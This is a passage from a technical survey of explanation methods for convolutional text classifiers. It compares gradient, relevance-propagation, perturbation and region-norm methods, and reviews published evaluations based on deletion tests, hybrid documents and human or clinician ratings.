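Cutting words out can also create a new phrase. Cutting "bad but" from "not bad but good" leaves "not good", which the network may react to strongly although the original text didn't contain it. Blanking words, by replacing their vectors with zeros, avoids joining distant words. Its effect is also easy to understand in a one-layer network, since a zero vector adds nothing to a filter's sum.

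Gradient methods partly share this problem. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector, but the changed vector usually doesn't belong to any word. Integrated gradients averages gradients over inputs in which every word vector has been shrunk toward zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an all-zero text isn't a valid input, but find that it works well as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. The norm and the contributions of winning regions use only the original text.

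### What each method explains and what it costs

The table compares the methods for one document with *n* words. A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes the gradients for one class.

| Method | Scores | Signed | Specific to a class | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of region vectors | phrases | no | no | activations before pooling | one forward pass |
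| Norm of gradient | words | no | if each class has its own score | gradients | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | words | yes | yes | gradients | one forward and one backward pass |
| Relevance propagation | words | yes | yes | all weights and activations | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | words | yes | yes | gradients | usually 20–300 forward and backward passes |
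| Deletion | words or phrases | yes | yes | outputs | one forward pass, plus one per word or phrase |
| LIME | words | yes | yes | outputs | thousands of forward passes |
| Shapley values | words or phrases | yes | yes | outputs | 2ⁿ forward passes for exact word scores, fewer with sampling |

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 samples per text for LIME. Computing exact Shapley values by trying every combination of words takes 64 passes for the small six-word review, but is infeasible for a 200-word accident report.

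Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni turn word scores into phrase scores by adding up the relevance of the words in each window. In the small network, this gives "superb acting" a score of +2, although that region contributes nothing. Word scores also don't show which filter was responsible. *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP* (2018) makes this point about gradient saliency, which combines all filters and window sizes. The paper instead reads the feature maps directly.

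Deletion takes much less computation in a one-layer network than the table suggests. A program that keeps the word scores and each filter's raw values from the first forward pass can test every word and phrase without running the convolution again. With a stride of 1, blanking a word affects at most *h* regions per branch. For each affected region, the program subtracts the word's score from the filter's raw value and applies the bias and ReLU. It then finds the filter's new maximum across all regions.

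## Experiments that compare the explanations

In a one-layer network, the contributions of the winning regions add up to the class score, apart from the final bias. This gives an exact standard for judging other explanations, but the published experiments use indirect tests. In some, researchers delete words and record how the predictions change. In others, people judge or use the highlighted text. Most of the methods compared are based on gradients or perturbation, and none of the experiments below includes the plain ranking by norm. Several include methods that credit winning regions and use the output weights, so they provide some evidence about explanations read from activations.

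### Deleting the highest-ranked words

In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) compared relevance propagation with gradient saliency on a network that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The network had 800 filters with two-word windows and classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly. In each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, the researchers ranked the words by their relevance to the post's true topic and replaced the words' vectors with zeros one after another.

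When the highest-ranked words were deleted first from correctly classified posts, accuracy fell faster with gradient saliency than with random deletions, and fastest with relevance propagation. When the lowest-ranked words were deleted first from misclassified posts, accuracy rose with relevance propagation, because its lowest-ranked words are those that count most against the true topic. With gradient saliency, these deletions had even less effect than random ones, because a word with a small gradient hardly matters in either direction.

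The small network is an example of why the sign matters. The gradient norm and gradient times input both rank "truly" and "superb" as the top two words, and deleting both words lowers the score from +1 to −2. The gradient norm ranks "dull" next, tied with "plot", and deleting "dull" raises the score to 0. Gradient times input, which here gives the same word scores as relevance propagation, ranks "dull" last. Over all six deletions, the score averages 1.33 below its original value with the gradient norm (breaking ties in text order) and 2.5 below it with gradient times input.

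In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras and colleagues repeated the test on networks with windows of one, two and three words. They also ran it on misclassified posts, deleting the words most relevant to the wrongly predicted topic. Relevance propagation did best in every version of the test. When they deleted the most relevant words from correctly classified posts, accuracy fell faster in the networks with longer windows, probably because removing a word in those networks also changes what the filters detect in its neighbors.

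They then used the scores to summarize each post as a weighted sum of its word vectors, and classified each summary by its nearest neighbors. For the network with two-word windows, this gave 78.5% accuracy with relevance propagation, 77.7% with gradient saliency and 62.1% with equal weights. The two saliency methods differ by less than one percentage point. Much of their gain over equal weights could come from the network's own prediction, because the researchers computed each word's relevance to the topic the network had predicted, so the summaries also contain information about that prediction.

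The deletion results support finding phrases from the winning regions and their output weights, because relevance propagation assigns relevance only to those regions. The results give less support to using the norm of region vectors, which ignores both which regions win and their output weights.

### A study with conflicting results

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations of convolutional, recurrent and transformer classifiers. The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the sentiment of movie reviews, and the sentiment of tweets. The convolutional networks had global max-pooling followed by a single linear layer.

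The deletion test replaced the top 10% of words with a mask token, then the top 20%, and so on up to the whole text. The table shows the area under the resulting performance curve for the convolutional networks, averaged over networks trained from different random starting weights. A lower area is better because it means performance fell sooner.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Movie reviews | Tweets |
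|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56 | 49 | 56 |
| Norm of gradient | 34 | 49 | 36 |
| Gradient times input, norm of the products | 32 | 49 | 36 |
| Gradient times input, mean of the products | 47 | 62 | 64 |
| Blanking single words | 54 | 60 | 61 |
| LIME | 56 | 59 | 66 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 52 | 60 | 65 |

The gradient norm did far better than random on two of the tasks. Gradient times input did equally well when the researchers took the norm of the products for each word, which removes their signs. When they took the mean, which keeps the signs, it did worse than random on both sentiment tasks, as did blanking, LIME and Shapley values. The movie review results are noisy, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points for the saliency methods.

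This conflicts with the newsgroup experiments, where the signed method performed better. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that taking the mean smooths out differences between the values. But the mean is the sum divided by the length of the word vector, so it ranks words in the same order as the usual form of gradient times input.

The result for blanking is especially puzzling because blanking measures how much the score falls without a word, so masking the words it ranks highest should do more damage than masking random ones. One possible reason is that the method blanks words with zeros while the test inserts a mask token, whose vector may activate some filters. The study doesn't test this. It also reports only one random baseline per dataset for all three kinds of network, so comparisons with random are approximate.

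Another criterion measures how well an explanation agrees with the words that people had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the gradient norm scored 0.60 for the convolutional networks on sentence pairs, compared with 0.47 for LIME and 0.30 for random scores. Two more criteria measure consistency, meaning whether cases with similar internal activations also get similar explanations.

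The last criterion is how well an explanation indicates the network's confidence. For each text, the researchers tried to predict the class probability from the difference between the words' saliency for the predicted class and their saliency for the other classes. For the convolutional networks on sentence pairs, the average error was 0.103 with Shapley values and 0.140 with the gradient norm. Ranking by the norm of region vectors would fail this test because the norm is the same for every class, so the difference would always be zero.

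### How far to trust deletion scores

A common deletion score averages the drop in the network's output over all steps. For a text with *N* words,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-i})\bigr]$$

where *f*(*x*) is the output for the full text and $f(x_{-i})$ is the output after deleting the first *i* words in the ranking. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. The figures of 1.33 and 2.5 for the small network are scores of this kind. If one deletes the highest-ranked words first, a higher score is better, and the result is called comprehensiveness. Sufficiency starts with the lowest-ranked words, and a lower score is better.

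Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best possible score depends on the network. In one of their examples, two linear models both output 1, one by adding inputs worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other by adding inputs worth 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Ranking the inputs by these values explains both models perfectly, yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, which depends more heavily on one input.

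Interactions between inputs also change the limits, and max-pooling creates such an interaction whenever a phrase occurs twice. Suppose a review consists of four separate phrases, and the small network responds only to "truly superb", which gives a score of 3. If that phrase is deleted first, the score is 3 below its original value at all four steps, so the average drop is 3. If two of the four phrases are "truly superb", the first deletion leaves the score unchanged and the best possible average is 2.25, so even a perfect ranking would look worse on this review than on the first.

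Edin and colleagues measured these limits for transformer classifiers by trying every deletion order on short restaurant and business reviews. The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be close to perfect or quite poor, depending on the model. They found 11 studies in leading venues that compare such scores across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may be misleading.

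Their remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Trying every order takes *N*! runs of the network, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, beam search extends only the *B* most promising orders at each step and takes about *BN*² runs. A beam of five was enough for four of the five datasets, but the news dataset needed a beam of 1,000.

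Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of methods within a model. On long Yelp reviews, for example, the correlation between sufficiency rankings before and after rescaling was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Rescaling would therefore probably not change the result of comparing relevance propagation with gradient saliency on the same newsgroup network, but it could change the result of Atanasova and colleagues' comparison between kinds of network. They found that convolutional networks had the best deletion scores for seven of nine methods and suggested that the networks' simple architecture was responsible. Another possible reason is that deleting a few words harms their predictions more, regardless of which explanation method is used to select the words.

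Even with rescaling, deletion can produce texts unlike anything in the training data. Edin and colleagues add that a deletion score is itself based on a way of measuring importance, so even within one model it may favor methods that measure importance similarly. They also caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out a different ranking of methods elsewhere, and none of their models was a convolutional network.

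### Finding the right sentence in a mixed document

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, keep sentences intact. They shuffle sentences from different test documents, join them in groups of ten and have the network classify each group. If the network predicts "electronics", the word that mattered most should usually come from a post about electronics. An explanation therefore counts as a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from a document with the predicted class.

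Their convolutional network had 150 filters with five-word windows and global max-pooling. They tested it on Yelp reviews, which have two classes, and on the 20 newsgroup topics. They also checked the top words against human-made lists of relevant words for 188 ordinary newsgroup posts. The table gives the percentage of hits for the convolutional network.

| Method | Mixed Yelp reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Human word lists |
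|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 66 | 21 | 8 |
| Norm of gradient | 68 | 79 | 74 |
| Gradient times input | 86 | 89 | 79 |
| Gradient times input, using the probability | 95 | 81 | 69 |
| Relevance propagation | 86 | 89 | 79 |
| Blanking one word at a time | 61 | 82 | 65 |
| Blanking seven words at a time | 70 | 84 | 65 |
| LIMSSE | 91 | 89 | 82 |

LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' version of LIME. It runs the network on 3,000 excerpts of one to six words, rather than on texts with random words removed, and fits a linear model to the scores. This suits a convolutional network because most excerpts contain complete phrases.

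Relevance propagation and gradient times input gave identical results, as theory predicts for a ReLU network with small biases. Both did better than the gradient norm on all three tests, which again supports reading phrases from the winning regions. This also adds to the doubt about the poor result that Atanasova and colleagues reported for signed gradient times input.

Blanking one word at a time did slightly worse than random on Yelp. Poerner and colleagues point to a known weakness of perturbation methods, which can miss relevant words when there are more of them than the method removes at once. A mixed review may contain several sentences of praise, so when a word in one is blanked, the others can still support the same prediction, as with the repeated "truly superb" in the small network. Blanking seven words at a time helped only a little.

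On Yelp, the hit rate of gradient times input rose from 86% to 95% when the researchers explained the probability instead of the class score. The probability also reflects how a word changes the other class's score, so this result supports Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze's practice of subtracting a phrase's contribution to the other class. With 20 topics, however, the same change lowered the hit rate from 89% to 81%.

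The test is somewhat noisy because a positive review can contain complaints and neutral remarks. It also checks only the top word, so an explanation could pass and be wrong about every other word. But the source of a sentence is a fairer standard than a person's opinion of which words are relevant. For example, the family name "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network may well learn to use it. Relevance propagation highlighted the name in one post where the human annotator hadn't marked it, and a comparison with the annotator's list would count this as an error.

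### What people can do with the highlighted text

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested whether explanations help people with three tasks. They used networks with 150 filters and a hidden layer after pooling, trained on Amazon product reviews (positive or negative) and on abstracts of arXiv papers (computer science, mathematics or physics). The networks had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94. In each task, people saw up to three pieces of text that an explanation method ranked highest.

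1. **Spotting the worse network.** Two networks had predicted the same class for a text. People compared the highlights and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. For the reviews, the worse network had trained for only one pass through the data (F1 of 0.81). For the abstracts, it had seen only a narrow subtopic of each field (0.85).
2. **Recognizing the prediction.** People saw only the top evidence for a prediction that had a probability above 90%, and guessed the predicted class.
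3. **Checking an uncertain prediction.** The probability was below 70%. People saw the predicted class, the class probabilities, and evidence for and against the prediction, but not the full text. They then guessed the true class.

A confident answer earned 1 point if correct and lost 1 if wrong, and a hesitant answer earned or lost 0.5. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. Three crowd workers answered each question about the reviews, and one student or graduate answered each question about the abstracts. The table shows the average scores, with the reviews first and the abstracts second.

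| Method | Worse network | Recognizing prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | **0.69** / **0.70** | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / **0.12** | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / **0.17** |
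| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | **0.07** / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | **0.10** / −0.11 |

DeepLIFT is similar to relevance propagation but explains the difference between the text's score and the score of a blank text. The decision trees approximate the layers after pooling and select phrases whose pooled values pass the trees' thresholds.

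No method helped much in spotting the worse network. For the reviews, even the best score wasn't significantly different from random, and the crowd workers rarely agreed with each other. For the abstracts, relevance propagation over phrases scored 0.24 when both networks were right, but −0.01 when both were wrong. The researchers also noticed that people tended to prefer the explanation that highlighted more text, which has little to do with the network's quality.

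LIME was best for recognizing predictions, and Grad-CAM-Text came close on the reviews. The misclassified texts are the most informative because the correct answer was the network's mistaken class, so people couldn't score well just by recognizing what the text was about. On misclassified reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.66, LIME 0.64, and relevance propagation over phrases 0.08. These scores are the study's best evidence that phrases read from activations can show which class a network has chosen.

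Uncertain predictions were much harder. For the reviews, none of the methods was significantly better than random words. For the abstracts, relevance propagation over phrases scored 0.60 on texts the network had classified correctly and −0.26 on misclassified ones, for an average of 0.17. People mostly accepted the network's answer, even when it was wrong.

An explanation can help a person in this task without being faithful to the network. In one successful case, the network had classified a computer science abstract as physics with a probability of 0.48, and relevance propagation selected "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. The person recognized the phrase as a computer science term and confidently chose the right field. The phrase would have been just as useful to them if the network had ignored it.

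Participants also said they sometimes rated a method lower because its highlights looked odd. A convolutional network's fixed windows often cut across phrases and sentences, so this could lower the ratings of any phrases extracted from the network, even if they show exactly what it used.

### Phrases rated by doctors

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained networks to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. Their main network replaces max-pooling with attention. For each code, it takes a weighted average of all the region vectors, with weights that add up to 1. They used an ordinary convolutional network with max-pooling as a baseline.

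For 100 predicted codes, a physician compared four-word phrases from several methods, each shown with five words of context on either side. For the attention network, the phrase was the region with the highest weight. For the max-pooling baseline, the researchers added up the output weights of all the filters that a region wins and chose the region with the highest total:

$$M_i^c = \sum_{j \in J_i} W_{cj}$$

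Here $J_i$ is the set of filters that region *i* wins and *c* is the code. This resembles the region's contribution but leaves out the activations, so a region that wins a filter by accident, with an activation close to zero, counts as much as one that matches the same filter strongly.

| Source of the phrase | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
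| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling network | 36 | 13 |

The max-pooling network came last, but this doesn't show that its activations are less informative than attention. The researchers didn't test whether multiplying each weight by its activation, which gives the exact contribution, would improve the phrases. The attention network was also better at predicting the codes, with an F1 score of 0.54 against 0.42, so it may have learned more about them.

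The second row is a good reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of faithfulness. To find these phrases, Mullenbach and colleagues looked for text with words similar to the official description of the code. No classifier was involved, yet the physician rated more of these phrases informative than those of any network. (The method did have an advantage, because the researchers excluded cases where no phrase shared a word with the description, about 12% of the total.)

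In *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) collected phrases across a whole dataset. They trained a convolutional network for each of ten conditions, such as advanced heart disease and alcohol abuse, on 1,610 discharge summaries that clinicians had labeled. The convolutional windows covered up to five words, and a single linear layer followed the max-pooling.

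They scored each region by the gradient of the training loss with respect to its values in the feature maps and used the highest result across filters. The loss measures how far the prediction is from a positive label. For a region *i* that wins filter *j*, the formula works out to

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_{ij}}\right| = \bigl(1 - \sigma(z)\bigr)\,|W_j|$$

and for a region that doesn't win the filter, it is zero. Like Mullenbach and colleagues' rule, this uses the winners and output weights but not the size of the activations. It also ignores the sign, so a phrase that counts against the condition can score as highly as one that supports it.

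As with gradients of the probability, the extra factor distorts rankings across documents. The same phrase, producing the same filter's highest activation, would score 90 times as high in a document where the network gives the condition a probability of 10% as in one where it gives 99%.

Clinicians still found the phrases convincing. For each condition, they rated the network's five most salient phrases and the five most important features of a classifier based on standard medical concepts, without knowing where the items came from. They used a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a direct indicator of the condition). The network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the concepts 1.9, a statistically significant difference over 300 ratings in total.

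Part of this difference may arise because the network's phrases are more specific than the concepts. The concepts for advanced heart disease include "Heart" and "Chest", while the network's phrases include "severe global left ventricular hypokinesis", which describes a weakly moving heart chamber. Gehrmann and colleagues also compared explanations of two different classifiers, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the saliency method. Because the clinicians saw the phrases without the documents, they could judge only how relevant a phrase was to the condition, not whether it had influenced a prediction.

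### The missing test of the norm

None of these results can replace a test of the norm, even where the phrases come from max-pooled activations. The table shows how the rules from the two medical studies would score the small network's main phrases for the positive class.

| Phrase | Norm | Sum of output weights won | Gradient of the loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb acting | **4.47** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
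| dull plot | 3.61 | −1 | **0.27** | −2 |
| truly superb | 3 | **+1** | **0.27** | **+3** |

The rules in the medical studies ignore activation sizes, which are all the norm uses. Good ratings for the medical phrases therefore don't support the norm, and Mullenbach and colleagues' low ratings don't count against it. Tixier and Baker and colleagues do use the norm to produce their phrase lists, but neither source evaluates the lists against another method or a random selection.

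In the deletion test on the small network, ranking regions by norm and blanking their words in that order removes "superb acting", then "dull plot", then "truly superb". The first deletion lowers the score by 2, the second returns it to its original value, the third leaves it 1 below the original, and the two remaining regions change nothing. The average drop is 1.0, compared with 2.6 for ranking by signed contributions, which is the highest value possible, and an average of 1.2 for a random order. Ranking by norm does worse than random here mainly because it removes the complaint before all of the praise is gone. This example was built by hand, so it doesn't show how often that happens in trained networks.

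The norm isn't meant to distinguish support from opposition, so deletion also isn't the fairest test of it. In a network with one linear layer after pooling, it would be fairer to compare each region's norm with the absolute size of its contribution to the class score, separately for each branch and over many documents. With more than two classes, one would use the region's contribution to the difference between the predicted class's score and the second-highest score. Comparing the norm with a random ranking and with a ranking by each region's largest single activation would show whether the norm adds anything. The test needs no altered text or human ratings, because all the necessary numbers are available from the forward pass that produces the prediction.
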